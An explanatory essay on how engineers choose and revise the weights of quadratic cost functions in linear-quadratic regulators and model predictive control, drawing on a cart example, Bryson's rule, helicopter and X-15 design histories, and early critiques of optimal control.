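# Cost-function weights as tuning parameters in optimal control, and what they show about fixed objectives

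## What does a linear-quadratic regulator compute?

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a feedback controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a system with linear dynamics. The engineer supplies a model of the system and two matrices of weights, Q and R. Q sets the penalty on deviations from the desired condition, and R sets the penalty on control effort. A standard calculation then produces the controller with the smallest total penalty. The LQR is a basic tool in control engineering, with textbook applications ranging from aircraft to web servers.

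Rudolf Kalman gave the method its modern form in a 1960 paper. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) traces the problem back to Wiener and Hall in about 1943. The earlier solutions used frequency responses and did not easily yield efficient algorithms.

In practice, engineers pick weights, look at how the resulting system behaves, and then pick others, so the weights seldom express a considered view of what anyone wants. This practice matters outside control engineering because people often complain that AI systems pursue objectives fixed in advance, and a regulator with a cost function looks like a very simple case of that. Whether it is one depends on what the calculation does with the weights.

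### A cart on a track

One example is a cart on a straight, frictionless track, with a motor that can accelerate it in either direction. The job is to bring the cart to a mark and keep it there.

The *state* of a system is a set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines the system's future behavior. The cart's state is its position p, measured from the mark, and its velocity v. Position alone is not enough, because a cart at rest on the mark and a cart crossing it at 2 m/s have the same position but will move differently under the same inputs. The *control input* u is the acceleration that the motor supplies. *Feedback* means continually computing u from the measured state rather than following a schedule set in advance. The *closed loop* is the cart together with the controller acting on it.

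Position changes at the rate v, and velocity at the rate u. Writing x for the column (p, v) and a dot for the rate of change, both facts fit into one equation:

ẋ = Ax + Bu, with A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [0; 1]

Semicolons separate the rows. A describes how the state changes when the motor is off, and B describes how the input affects the state. Most real systems are approximately linear only near some operating point, and engineers work with that approximation.

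A linear feedback law for the cart has the form u = −k₁p − k₂v, where the numbers k₁ and k₂ are the *gains*. The motor imitates a spring of stiffness k₁ that pulls the cart towards the mark and a damper of strength k₂ that resists motion. Any pair of positive gains will eventually bring the cart to rest on the mark, so stability alone does not determine which pair to use. *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems* (Kwakernaak and Sivan, 1972) makes this point about linear systems in general: if the input can reach every part of the state, feedback can make the closed loop as fast as one likes, but the theorem that guarantees this does not specify how fast it should be. Faster motion needs larger inputs, and motors have limits. The cost function expresses this trade-off between speed and input size.

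### The cost and its solution

The cost is an integral over all future time:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The superscript T marks the transpose, which turns a column into a row, so each product is a single number. For the cart, with Q = diag(q₁, q₂) and R = r, the quantity under the integral is q₁p² + q₂v² + ru². The three terms penalise, in order, distance from the mark, speed, and hard use of the motor. Because p, v and u are squared, a position error of 2 m adds four times as much to the integral per second as an error of 1 m, and an error to the left adds the same amount as an equal error to the right.

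The weights set the relative importance of quantities measured in different units. With q₁ = r = 1, being 1 m off for a second adds as much to the cost function as accelerating at 1 m/s² for a second. With r = 0.01, it adds as much as accelerating at 10 m/s² for a second. The input term is needed because, as Kwakernaak and Sivan explain, minimising the state error alone generally requires inputs of unlimited size.

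To find the minimising law, one solves the *algebraic Riccati equation* for a symmetric matrix P, and then reads off the gains:

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP

The equation looks arbitrary until one sees what it is for. Chen, in *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control*, derives it by completing the square. Take the quantity xᵀPx and work out how fast it changes as the system moves. Add the running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu. If P satisfies the Riccati equation, the sum collapses to a single squared term, (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx). Integrating from the start x₀ until the system has come to rest gives

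J = x₀ᵀPx₀ + ∫ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

The first part depends only on where the system starts, so no controller can change it. The second part is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = −Kx. The control law u = −Kx is therefore optimal, and x₀ᵀPx₀ is the lowest cost attainable from x₀. The same K is best from every starting state, a property that MIT's *Interpreting LQR in the Frequency Domain* (2026) singles out as remarkable.

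Four conditions must hold. R must be positive definite, so that every nonzero input adds to the cost, and Q must never assign a negative cost. The input must also be able to influence every unstable part of the system. In Chen's counterexample, the state grows exponentially and the input does not affect it, so the cost is infinite whatever the controller does. Finally, the cost must reflect every part of the state that would not decay by itself. If q₁ = 0, for example, the optimal controller brakes the cart to a halt and leaves it wherever it stops, because no term in the cost depends on its distance from the mark.

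The law also needs the whole state as input. If the cart's sensors measure only position, an estimator has to calculate the velocity from those readings.

### Solving the cart by hand

Write P = [a b; b c]. Multiplying out the Riccati equation leaves three ordinary equations:

q₁ − b²/r = 0

a − bc/r = 0

2b + q₂ − c²/r = 0

The first gives b = ±√(q₁r). Luders (2010), in *Recitation # 8*, who works through the same system with r = 1, discards the negative root because P has to be positive definite. (The negative root would have the motor push the cart away from the mark.) The third equation then gives c = √(r(q₂ + 2√(q₁r))). Since B picks out the bottom row of P, the gains are b/r and c/r:

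k₁ = √(q₁/r)

k₂ = √(q₂/r + 2√(q₁/r))

The cart's computer needs only these two numbers. It multiplies the position by one and the velocity by the other, adds the results and reverses the sign. The engineer used the cost function to calculate the two numbers beforehand, and the running controller neither stores nor evaluates that function.

With this law in place the cart obeys p̈ + k₂ṗ + k₁p = 0, the equation of a mass on a damped spring. The usual way of writing that equation is p̈ + 2ζω₀ṗ + ω₀²p = 0, where the *natural frequency* ω₀ sets the pace of the motion and the *damping ratio* ζ sets its shape. Released from rest, a cart with ζ below 1 swings past the mark before it settles, and a cart with ζ of 1 or more does not. Matching the coefficients gives

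ω₀ = √k₁ = (q₁/r)^(1/4)

ζ = k₂/(2√k₁) = √(1/2 + q₂/(4√(q₁r)))

Some of these effects are hard to guess from the cost. The velocity weight q₂ has no effect on the natural frequency. Because of the fourth root, doubling the natural frequency means cutting r by a factor of sixteen, which makes the motor's first push four times as strong. No choice of weights can bring the damping ratio below 1/√2, about 0.71, so an engineer who wanted a bouncier cart could not get one from this cost.

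The following table gives the behaviour for five sets of weights when the cart has to move 1 m from rest. The last column is the longest delay between measurement and motor response at which the closed loop stays stable.

| q₁, q₂, r | k₁ | k₂ | ζ | Distance past the mark | Time to stay within 2 cm | Largest acceleration | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4 cm | 6.0 s | 1 m/s² | 0.74 s |
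| 1, 0, 0.01 | 10 | 4.47 | 0.71 | 4 cm | 1.9 s | 10 m/s² | 0.23 s |
| 1, 0, 100 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 4 cm | 19 s | 0.1 m/s² | 2.3 s |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | none | 5.8 s | 1 m/s² | 0.65 s |
| 1, 14, 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | none | 15 s | 1 m/s² | 0.38 s |

Changing r makes the same motion faster or slower. Åström and Murray, in *Feedback Systems*, show the equivalent effect on a model of an aircraft that steers by directing its thrust. As they raise the control weight from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000, the aircraft takes longer to reach its new position. A moderate velocity weight, q₂, removes the overshoot and adds almost no time, while a large one makes the cart move very slowly.

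### Only the ratios of the weights matter

The cart has three weights, but its gains depend only on q₁/r and q₂/r. In every LQR problem, only the relative sizes of the weights affect the gains. If Q and R are both multiplied by the same positive number c, then cP solves the new Riccati equation, since each term in it has grown by the factor c. In the formula K = R⁻¹BᵀP, the c in P cancels the c in R, so the gains stay the same. Boisgérault, in *Optimal Control*, states that only the relative values of the two weights matter for a system with one state and one input.

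The size of the cost is therefore not meaningful on its own. If the cart starts at rest 1 m from the mark, the minimum cost with weights 1, 0 and 1 is √2, or about 1.41. With weights 1000, 0 and 1000, the minimum cost is about 1,414, but the cart moves in exactly the same way. Chen puts a factor of ½ in front of the integral, as many textbooks do, and gets the same gains as those who leave it out.

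### Overshoot, settling time and margins

The people who commission a control system set *specifications*, which are requirements on the closed loop stated separately from the cost J, and seldom ask for a low value of J itself. Specifications usually concern a few standard quantities.

Two of them describe the response to a step, a sudden change in the desired position. *Overshoot* is how far the system goes beyond its final value, as a percentage of that value. *Settling time* is how long it takes to come within 2% of the final value and stay there, though some engineers use 1% or 5%. When ζ is below 1, Åström and Murray give the overshoot of a system like the cart as e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) and the settling time as roughly 4/(ζω₀). At the cart's minimum damping ratio, the overshoot is 4%.

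Neither quantity appears in the cost. Suppose there is a wall 2 cm beyond the mark. The cart in the table's first row is optimal for its weights but hits the wall, because the integral penalizes being 4 cm too far the same as being 4 cm short. The cart in the fourth row stops in time, but its controller scores worse on the first row's cost, at 1.50 against 1.41. The cost also has no deadline. It adds up squared error for as long as any remains, and doesn't treat error below 2% differently. It doesn't enforce a limit on the motor either, since the integral of u² can be small even if u briefly exceeds what the motor can deliver.

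Stability margins are even less directly related to the cost. They measure how much the real system can differ from the model before the closed loop becomes unstable. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable, for instance because the motor pushes harder than its data sheet specifies. The *phase margin* is the extra lag that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. It is given in degrees, with 360° to a full cycle of oscillation, and measured at the frequency where a signal going once round the loop returns at its original size. Åström and Murray regard gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30° to 60° as reasonable, but they warn that the two figures can mislead. One of their examples has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70°, yet still oscillates badly after a step.

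The cart in the first row has an unlimited gain margin, since increasing the gain never destabilises it, and a phase margin of about 65°. At the relevant frequency, 65° corresponds to a delay of 0.74 s, the limit in the table. The cart in the second row has the same phase margin but responds about three times as fast, so it tolerates a delay of only 0.23 s. A designer who reduces r to get a quicker cart also reduces its tolerance for delay. J does not measure this loss, because it is computed on the assumption that A and B are exactly right and that signals arrive instantly. The structure of the solution guarantees good margins for regulators that measure the full state, although no term in J rewards them.

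For the cart, an engineer can use the formulas to calculate suitable weights from a desired overshoot and settling time. This is rarely possible for systems with six or ten states, so the engineer has to start with a guess, often from *Bryson's rule*, which sets each weight from the largest acceptable value of its variable. The engineer then computes the gains and checks the closed loop against the specifications.

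## How do engineers choose and revise the weights?

Engineers mostly choose weights by trial and error. If the first guess falls short of the specifications, they change Q and R, compute new gains, simulate the closed loop and check the specifications again. Lindsay (1969), in *Selection of Weighting Matrices for the Design of Linear Regulator Systems*, called this the most extensively used method, and complained that nothing guarantees an acceptable Q in a feasible number of trials. The lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)* describe the same procedure and recommend regarding the LQR as "a mathematical recipe" for carrying out a design, because the result depends so heavily on Q and R.

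Adjusting the gains directly would be simpler for the cart, which has two gains and three weights. But a helicopter model with 11 states and three controls has 33 gains, and many combinations of them would make the helicopter unstable. Diagonal Q and R matrices for the same model have only 14 entries, and any positive values make the closed loop stable on the model, provided the controls can influence its unstable parts. The engineer can therefore try different weights without losing stability in the simulation.

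### Bryson's rule

Bryson's rule comes from a 1969 textbook, *Applied Optimal Control*, by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho. Q and R are diagonal, and each weight is one over the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable:

qᵢ = 1/(largest acceptable xᵢ)²

rⱼ = 1/(largest acceptable uⱼ)²

Each term in the cost then equals 1 when its variable is at its limit. This scaling matters most when the variables have different units. A pitch angle of 0.05 radians is noticeable to a pilot, but with equal weights it would add almost nothing to the cost compared with a speed error of 5 feet per second. The textbook chapter *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)* calls the rule simple and reasonable, but often only the start of a trial-and-error design.

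MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) has a version with extra factors for the later rounds:

qᵢ = αᵢ²/(largest acceptable xᵢ)²

rⱼ = ρβⱼ²/(largest acceptable uⱼ)²

The αᵢ² add up to 1, and so do the βⱼ². Changing the α's shifts emphasis among the states, changing the β's shifts it among the inputs, and changing ρ shifts it between states and inputs. The engineer sets the acceptable values once and then adjusts only these factors.

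### Revising the cart's weights

Suppose the cart starts at rest 0.5 m from the mark, and the customer wants it to stay within 1 cm of the mark after 2.5 s. It should not go faster than 1 m/s or accelerate at more than 2 m/s². Bryson's rule gives q₁ = 1/0.5² = 4, q₂ = 1/1² = 1 and r = 1/2² = 0.25. The formulas for the gains then give

k₁ = √(4/0.25) = 4

k₂ = √(1/0.25 + 2 × 4) = √12 ≈ 3.46

The natural frequency is √4 = 2 rad/s and the damping ratio is 3.46/4 ≈ 0.87. The cart settles in about 2.2 s and overshoots by 2 mm. Its initial acceleration is 4 × 0.5 = 2 m/s², exactly the limit. Bryson's rule always gives this result for this system, because √(q₁/r) is the largest acceptable acceleration divided by the largest acceptable offset.

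But the cost still does not enforce that limit. If a shove leaves the cart 0.5 m from the mark and moving away at 1 m/s, both states are at their acceptable values, yet the controller commands 4 × 0.5 + 3.46 × 1 ≈ 5.5 m/s².

The first design meets the specifications. If the customer then asks for half the settling time, the natural frequency has to double, so the engineer multiplies q₁ by 16. With this change (second row of the table below), the cart overshoots by 1.4 cm and settles in 1.4 s instead of 1.1 s. Increasing the velocity weight from 1 to 4 restores the damping.

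| q₁, q₂, r | k₁ | k₂ | ζ | Overshoot | Settling time | Top speed | Largest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0.25 | 4 | 3.46 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 2.2 s | 0.40 m/s | 2 m/s² |
| 64, 1, 0.25 | 16 | 6 | 0.75 | 2.8% | 1.4 s | 0.88 m/s | 8 m/s² |
| 64, 4, 0.25 | 16 | 6.93 | 0.87 | 0.4% | 1.1 s | 0.81 m/s | 8 m/s² |
| 4, 0.44, 0.25 | 4 | 3.12 | 0.78 | 2.0% | 1.8 s | 0.43 m/s | 2 m/s² |

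The third row has the right settling time, but it needs four times the acceleration and tolerates half as much delay, 0.17 s instead of 0.35 s. The engineer picked its weights, 64 and 4, because they gave that settling time, and they no longer represent anyone's limits. Under Bryson's rule, they would mean a largest acceptable offset of 12.5 cm and a largest acceptable speed of 0.5 m/s, yet the cart starts 50 cm away and reaches 0.81 m/s.

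If the customer insists on both 1.1 s and 2 m/s², no weights can meet both requirements. The initial acceleration from 0.5 m is half of k₁, so k₁ can be at most 4 and the natural frequency at most 2 rad/s. The shortest settling time at that frequency is about 1.8 s, in the table's last row, where the overshoot just fits inside the 1 cm band. The engineer has to ask the customer to accept a slower cart or pay for a stronger motor, or else give up linear feedback. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and braking equally hard for another half second would bring the cart to rest on the mark in 1 s, but no law of the form u = −k₁p − k₂v produces that motion.

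### Penalising a different quantity

Engineers can also change what the cost penalises. They define an output z = Hx, a combination of states they want to keep small, and minimise the integral of z² + ru² instead of weighting each state separately. This is the same as setting Q = HᵀH. *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)* describes such outputs as design parameters, unlike measured outputs, which depend on the available sensors.

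For the cart, one could penalise z = 2p + v, which is zero when the cart's speed towards the mark, in metres per second, is twice its distance from the mark in metres. A cart that keeps to this pattern reduces its error by a factor of e (about 2.7) every half second. If the control weight r is small, the optimal controller quickly brings the cart to that pattern and then holds it there. With r = 0.01, the gains are 20 and 11.8, and the motion has a fast part that decays by a factor of e in 0.10 s and a slow part that takes 0.49 s to do so. The engineer has set the slow part almost directly by choosing the 2 in 2p + v. The drawback is a large first push, 10 m/s² from 0.5 m.

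Engineers don't want to control 2p + v for its own sake. In *Weight Design for Optimal Control*, Schenato, Babetto and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that they put the cost on the output of a "virtual sensor" although they really want to control a different output.

MIT OpenCourseWare's notes apply the method to a Boeing 747. In cruise the aircraft has a weaving motion called Dutch roll, with a damping ratio of only about 0.03. Penalising the yaw rate, the speed at which the nose swings left or right, would make the controller resist every steady turn, so the notes pass the yaw rate through a filter that removes its steady part and penalise what is left. With a control weight of 0.1, the damping ratio rises to about 0.4. Simple feedback of the filtered yaw rate reaches about 0.3 at best, and the notes leave open whether the difference justifies a more complicated controller.

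Output weighting reduces the number of weights engineers must choose, but they still have to search for suitable values. In *Modern Control Design*, Tewari (2002) uses it for a flexible bomber whose specifications allow overshoots of 2 m/s² in vertical acceleration and 0.03 rad/s in pitch rate, and a settling time of 5 s. Finding suitable weights took some trial and error.

Some engineers calculate the weights from one specification and then check the others. Hofmann, Riedel and McRuer (1980) did this for a UH-1H helicopter in *Practical Optimal Flight Control System Design for Helicopter Aircraft*, starting from *bandwidth*, roughly the highest frequency at which the system still follows commands. In a system with one state and ẋ = u, the optimal gain √(q/r) is also the bandwidth in radians per second, so an engineer who wants 3 rad/s sets q/r to 9. Hofmann and colleagues used relationships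 of this kind to set the weights, then used older frequency-response methods to check the degree of stability, the control activity and the sensitivity to modelling errors. They expected to go back and forth between the two steps. They also found it extremely important to penalise how fast the controls move rather than how far, and in their experience such details could separate practical solutions from nonsense.

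### The Honeywell programme

By the mid-1970s, control theorists had been writing about optimal regulators for about 15 years, but few engineers were using them. From 1974 to 1979, the US Office of Naval Research paid Honeywell to find out how to change that. The final report, *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), lists the theory's promised benefits: optimal performance, guaranteed stability, coordinated use of several controls, and design by computer. It concludes that, with few exceptions, these had not materialised.

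One reason was that engineers already had methods that worked for their problems and dealt directly with the quantities in their specifications, such as gain and phase margins, bandwidth, response time and peak overshoot. With the optimal method, they had to specify Q and R instead, and it was unclear how to choose them. Harvey and colleagues considered the method's most important weakness to be that the calculation had no connection with the key specifications. An engineer who needed a phase margin of 45° could not look up the matching Q. The team therefore assumed that the main task was to relate the weights to the specifications.

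Their solution for systems with one input generalises the 2p + v example. They showed that any quadratic cost for such a system can be replaced by one of the form ∫(z² + Ru²) dt that gives the same gains, where z is a single combination of the states. For a system with n states, the engineer then has n numbers to choose: R and the n − 1 numbers that define z.

The closed loop's motion is a sum of *modes*, each with its own decay rate and oscillation frequency. As R shrinks, some modes approach fixed values that depend only on z. The others keep getting faster, in a standard arrangement called a Butterworth pattern. So the engineer decides which slow modes the system should have, works out the z that produces them, and then reduces R until the bandwidth is high enough.

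For systems with several inputs, the modes also have directions. For example, a slow mode in a helicopter might be mostly forward speed with a little pitch. The Honeywell team derived formulas that compute the weights from the desired modes and directions. They tried the method on a flight control system and a jet engine.

The engineer still has to decide which modes to ask for, and a specification such as 2% overshoot or a limit on control movement does not determine them. The final report's claim that choosing the weights "is no longer a trial-and-error procedure" is therefore too strong. Its example, a pitch controller for the CH-47 Chinook helicopter in hover, compares four control weights ranging from 0.09 to 900. A faster controller follows commands better but relies more on a model that leaves out the dynamics of the rotors and the speed limits of the actuators. The Honeywell team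 warned that these controllers were illustrations and not of flight quality.

The team also found that its diagnosis was incomplete. It had assumed that the usual specifications would carry over to systems with several inputs, but checking each loop's margins separately missed dangerous combinations of errors. These systems therefore had no valid margin specification that engineers could relate the weights to, and much of the later work went into creating one.

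### Two controllers for a Chinook

A few years later, Holdridge (1985), a Stanford doctoral student supervised by Bryson, used the method to design two controllers and tested them in flight on a CH-47 research helicopter at NASA's Ames Research Center. *A Modern Control Design Methodology With Application To The CH-47 Helicopter*, which describes this work, still lists the lack of physical intuition for choosing cost functions among the drawbacks of optimal methods, along with the shortage of operational systems designed with them.

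The first controller was for cruising at about 60 knots. In a normal helicopter, a pilot who wants to speed up has to pitch the nose down, add thrust to hold altitude, and then readjust both. This controller had to let the pilot command airspeed with one lever and climb rate with another, so that changing one didn't disturb the other.

Holdridge began by choosing units. He judged that 1 foot per second of airspeed or climb rate mattered about as much to a pilot as 0.01 radians of pitch, and that a pilot would be comfortable using 0.1 inches of control movement to get it. After converting the model to these units, he could use identity matrices as the first weights, which is Bryson's rule in another form. He also included the speed of the control movements in the cost, because a safety device switched off the experimental system if the controls moved too fast. He wanted to avoid needless disconnections,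 and there were few in flight.

The helicopter's sensors were noisy, so the controller included an estimator, and the design needed figures for sensor noise and wind gusts as well as Q and R. The first version followed airspeed commands too slowly. Holdridge tried replacing the measured noise figures with others that gave a good response, and separately tried an inverse method that found the weights and noise figures together. The first version had the smallest airspeed error in simulated turbulence, typically 1.0 feet per second against 1.4 for the inverse design, but he preferred the inverse design because it also responded well to commands.

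He later discovered that the first version had been slow because he had not been feeding the pilot's commands into the estimator correctly. Once he corrected this, the original design responded well too. His changes to the noise figures and weights had worked around a mistake elsewhere in the controller.

In flight tests of four controllers, the airspeed responses all resembled the simulations, but the pitch motion was less damped than predicted, probably because the model left out the rotor dynamics. For one controller, Holdridge had to halve the overall gains in pitch and thrust to get an acceptable response, so the gains no longer minimised the cost function they came from. The pilots were impressed by how well the system held airspeed and climb rate, but they found it "sloppy" in gusts and did not fully accept the way it moved between settings. There was no time to revise it for better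 handling.

The second controller was for hovering. When the pilot moved a control, the helicopter had to fly at a matching velocity in that direction, and when the pilot let go, it had to hold its position. The model had 11 states and three controls. Holdridge again started with identity matrices, penalising three velocities and three rates of control movement. He then simplified the controller from 11 internal states to five. The simplified version was unstable, and he had to change the penalised outputs and their weights many times before his optimisation program found a stable one.

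In simulation, this controller had good velocity responses but poorly damped pitch motion. In flight, the pitch motion was marginally stable or slightly unstable. Holdridge first tried the standard fix of changing the weights, but it did not work. His program minimised the average cost in random gusts, so the assumed strength of each gust affected the result much as a weight would. Vertical gusts disturb the pitch angle most, so he then raised their assumed strength from 2.3 to 10 feet per second, a value he described as unrealistically high. With this one change, and with only the pitch-related part of the controller free to vary, the program found a design that raised the damping ratio of the main pitch oscillation from 0.24 to 0.40 on the model.

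The gust strength was supposed to match real weather, but Holdridge knowingly used a new, incorrect figure because the resulting controller flew better.

In the test flights, commands to fly forward had also made the helicopter roll, which did not happen in the simulation. Changing the cost function could not correct this because the model did not include the effect. Holdridge removed one gain that linked the forward command to the controls and added others to the loop that held sideways position.

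The redesign took two or three days. In the final flights the instability and the rolling were gone, although the pitch motion was still less damped than in simulation. The helicopter followed velocity commands well in all three directions and held its height and sideways position. Its fore-and-aft position hold was only marginally acceptable, even after Holdridge had spent much flight time adjusting the position-loop gains by hand.

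This was one research project on one helicopter, and its simplified controller lacked the standard LQR guarantees. But it shows that an engineer may adjust many things besides Q and R. Holdridge concluded that there is no substitute for experience, including in selecting outputs and their weights, and that designing the control logic is often the easiest and fastest step. Software, hardware changes and ground testing made up most of the work.

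### Weights in model predictive control

Engineers still tune weights by hand in *model predictive control* (MPC), a widely used method related to the LQR. An MPC controller uses a model to predict the system's behaviour over a limited period ahead, and finds the sequence of inputs with the lowest cost. It applies the first input, measures the system again and solves a new problem at the next step. It can also enforce hard limits, so an MPC controller for the cart, given 2 m/s² as a constraint, could come close to the fast manoeuvre that linear feedback cannot produce. Unlike the cart's original computer, it stores the cost function and minimises it while running, but the weights normally stay where the engineer set them.

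*Tune Weights*, a guide from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, gives detailed advice on setting weights. The engineer first chooses a scale factor for every input and output, which deals with units as Bryson's rule does, and then leaves these factors unchanged. The three main kinds of weights apply to errors in the outputs, the distance of the inputs from any target values, and changes in the inputs from one step to the next.

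If there are too few inputs to control every output exactly, the engineer has to rank the outputs. MathWorks suggests a weight of 0.05 for an output where large errors are acceptable, 0.2 for below-average priority, 1 for average, 5 for above average and 20 where errors must be small. The default weight on input changes is 0.1. One suggested approach is to keep the weight of an average-priority output at 1 and adjust the other weights relative to it, because only the ratios matter.

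The first simulations should have no constraints and a perfect model, so that the engineer can see the effects of the weights alone. The next ones should include errors in the model. If performance gets much worse and the system is stable without control, MathWorks recommends making the controller less aggressive by multiplying the weights on input changes by about two and dividing the other weights by the same factor. Its software has a slider for this kind of adjustment. The engineer reduces the weight on every output error because the model may be wrong, without having decided that the errors matter less.

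MathWorks considers the tuning finished when performance is acceptable both with and without model errors. If performance has improved but is still too poor with model errors, it recommends changing the weights further in the same direction. If the new weights make no noticeable difference, it recommends restoring the old ones and working on the estimator instead.

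## Is the quadratic cost what the engineer wants?

The quadratic cost is usually not what the engineer wants, and control engineers have said so openly since the early 1960s. They kept using quadratic costs because the calculation reliably turns weights into controllers, which they can judge for themselves. Some weights, though, stand for money, energy or another quantity that someone does want to keep down, and telling those cases from the rest takes some care.

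### Cut and try

In September 1962 the US Air Force invited mathematicians and engineers to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio to discuss whether optimal control was practical. The introduction to the Aeronautical Systems Division's *Proceedings of the Optimum System Synthesis Conference* (1963) describes a "Great Optimization Paradox". Theorists had more and more ways of solving optimisation problems, while designers had problems that they could not, or perhaps should not, express as optimisation problems. The main difficulty was that nobody could state the requirements precisely. Cost, weight or reliability often mattered more than performance, and designers could not say how much performance they would give up for how much reliability. The methods were more promising when designers had one clear quantity to minimise, such as time, fuel or expected miss distance. The worst failures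 came from applying them to ill-defined problems.

Philip Reynolds and Edmund Rynaski of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory told the conference about their attempts to design flight controllers with the LQR. Kalman's institute had let them use its computer program for solving the Riccati equation, so they had little trouble with the calculation, but they did have trouble with the cost function. They could justify the error terms because they wanted to keep errors small, but they only needed the control movements to stay below a limit, not to be as small as possible, so they could not justify the control term in the same way. They also considered the balance between the error and control terms arbitrary, and called this the real weakness of the cost function as a criterion of performance.

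One of Reynolds and Rynaski's examples was the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, flying at Mach 4.8 and 77,000 feet. They penalised its pitch rate, its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the elevator command. They kept the weight on the elevator command at 1 and tried several values for the other two weights, which they set equal to each other. The figures below follow from their published closed-loop equations.

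| Weight on angle of attack and pitch rate | Damping ratio of the pitch oscillation | Time for the slowest part of the motion to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|
| no controller | 0.05 | 4.4 s |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.36 s |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.35 s |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 s |

All three controllers are optimal, each for its own weights. Oddly, the heaviest penalty on errors leaves the slowest tail. Reynolds and Rynaski judged the simulated responses by what they already knew about good responses, and remarked that some were "more optimum" than others.

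They described a two-step method. First, they used physical intuition to choose which variables to penalise, and to that extent they used the cost as a real measure of performance. Then they varied the weighting factor by "cut-and-try" until the aircraft responded well. "The real criterion of performance," they wrote, "is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure."

They also tried to get pilots' preferences into the cost. Their laboratory had spent 15 years finding out which aircraft pilots like to fly, so they used a well-behaved jet, the T-33, with some added damping, as a model for the sideways and rolling motion of an X-15-type aircraft. The cost penalised departures from the model's motion. The simulated aircraft improved at every point they examined in its descent. At the last point, they made the weights on the errors five times as large relative to the control weight, and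 the aircraft followed the model closely, though with larger gains. The error terms now had some connection with what pilots want, but the designer still had to decide by trial how closely the aircraft should follow the model.

Reynolds and Rynaski still saw some use in the method, having obtained acceptable responses with reasonable elevator movements, but they thought it needed a better account of how the cost function affects the controller. A follow-up report, *Design of Linear Flight Control Systems Using Optimal Control Theory* (Rynaski, Reynolds and Shed, 1964), examined the relationship between the weighting factors and the motion of the aircraft. Honeywell's engineers were still working on that relationship in the late 1970s.

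### Can one number describe good performance?

Obermayer and Muckler's 1965 report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, quotes the remark about judgment but omits a few words, which makes Reynolds and Rynaski seem to call the whole cost a cut-and-try parameter. In the original, the phrase applies only to the weighting factor.

Obermayer and Muckler's own objection was broader. Optimisation ranks all possible controllers by a single number, but even quite simple systems have many aspects of performance that matter. The engineer has to combine these into one formula and can only do so imperfectly. They concluded that the choice of formula is arbitrary and subjective, and that it may be pointless to work hard to find the best controller "in some narrow, individualistic sense". They turned instead to Kalman's inverse problem, which is to find the costs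 that a given controller minimises.

The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The fact that performance has many aspects does not by itself prevent a single ranking. People who buy a car weigh its price against its safety and size, and still choose one. If an engineer can consistently say which of any two controllers is better, some numerical score will reproduce those choices. But the score may look nothing like an integral of squares, and the engineer may not know what it is before seeing the controllers. Subjectivity is also less of a defect than the paper suggests. A companion report quotes another engineer, Kovatch, who expected some arbitrariness on physical grounds, since good performance in one application may not be good in another.

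Obermayer and Muckler's companion report, *Modern Control System Theory and Human Control Functions*, gives a more specific example of what the theory leaves open. Suppose a motor can only push so hard. The engineer can treat this as a strict limit, and for many tasks the optimal controller will then switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other. Or the engineer can penalise the use of force heavily enough that the limit rarely matters, and with a quadratic cost the optimal controller is then linear feedback. The strict limit may give a faster system, while the penalty leaves some force in reserve for unexpected disturbances. Both are reasonable ways to describe the same motor, but they lead to very different "optimal" controllers. Obermayer and Muckler thought that the best designs probably still came from comparing alternatives and using judgment.

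They had mixed views on varying the weights. If engineers use the cost to find a system that they like for other reasons, it is no longer clear what "optimal" means. But they thought varying the weights could be very valuable as a way to produce candidates for an experienced engineer to look at.

### An attack and a defence

Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), in *Good, bad, or optimal?*, criticised the controllers themselves. They argued that control based on quadratic costs, which others had proposed for keeping industrial plants near a steady state, is usually not feasible and can have serious defects where it is.

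Reynolds and Rynaski had already met a feasibility problem. Because the optimal law uses every state, their re-entry aircraft would have needed eight feedback channels, with gains that changed during the descent. They saw no advantage in the results that would justify this complexity. A cost that penalises only errors and control movements gives no weight to the number of sensors, so minimising the cost will not reduce that number. The same is true of any other defect the cost leaves out. If an engineer has good reason to reject a controller with the lowest possible cost, the cost was not a full statement of what the engineer wanted.

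Michael Athans of MIT gave a defence of quadratic costs that holds even if they do not express what the engineer wants. *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (Athans, 1972), an article for economists, divides the design into stages. The designer first works out an ideal course for the system, ignoring uncertainty. This calculation can use a detailed nonlinear model and a cost of any form, including penalties for whatever the designer wants to avoid. The real system will stray from the ideal course, so the designer then adds a feedback controller to correct the deviations, and the quadratic cost is used in this later stage.

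The feedback design uses a linear model, which is accurate only close to the ideal course. For example, air resistance on a car grows with the square of its speed v. If the car should travel at 30 m/s, the linear approximation to v² is 900 + 60(v − 30). This is off by 1 at 31 m/s (960 instead of 961) and by 100 at 40 m/s (1,500 instead of 1,600), so a deviation ten times as large produces an error a hundred times as large. Athans shows that the errors of a linear model generally depend on the squares and products of the deviations. A controller that keeps the squared deviations small therefore also keeps the model accurate, or "honest", as Athans puts it. For the same reason, someone who used a quadratic model would need a cubic criterion.

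This explains the squares without assuming that anyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of an error. But it does not guarantee an accurate model, because even the smallest achievable deviations may be large. A car with a weak engine on a steep hill will fall far below 30 m/s whatever the weights are.

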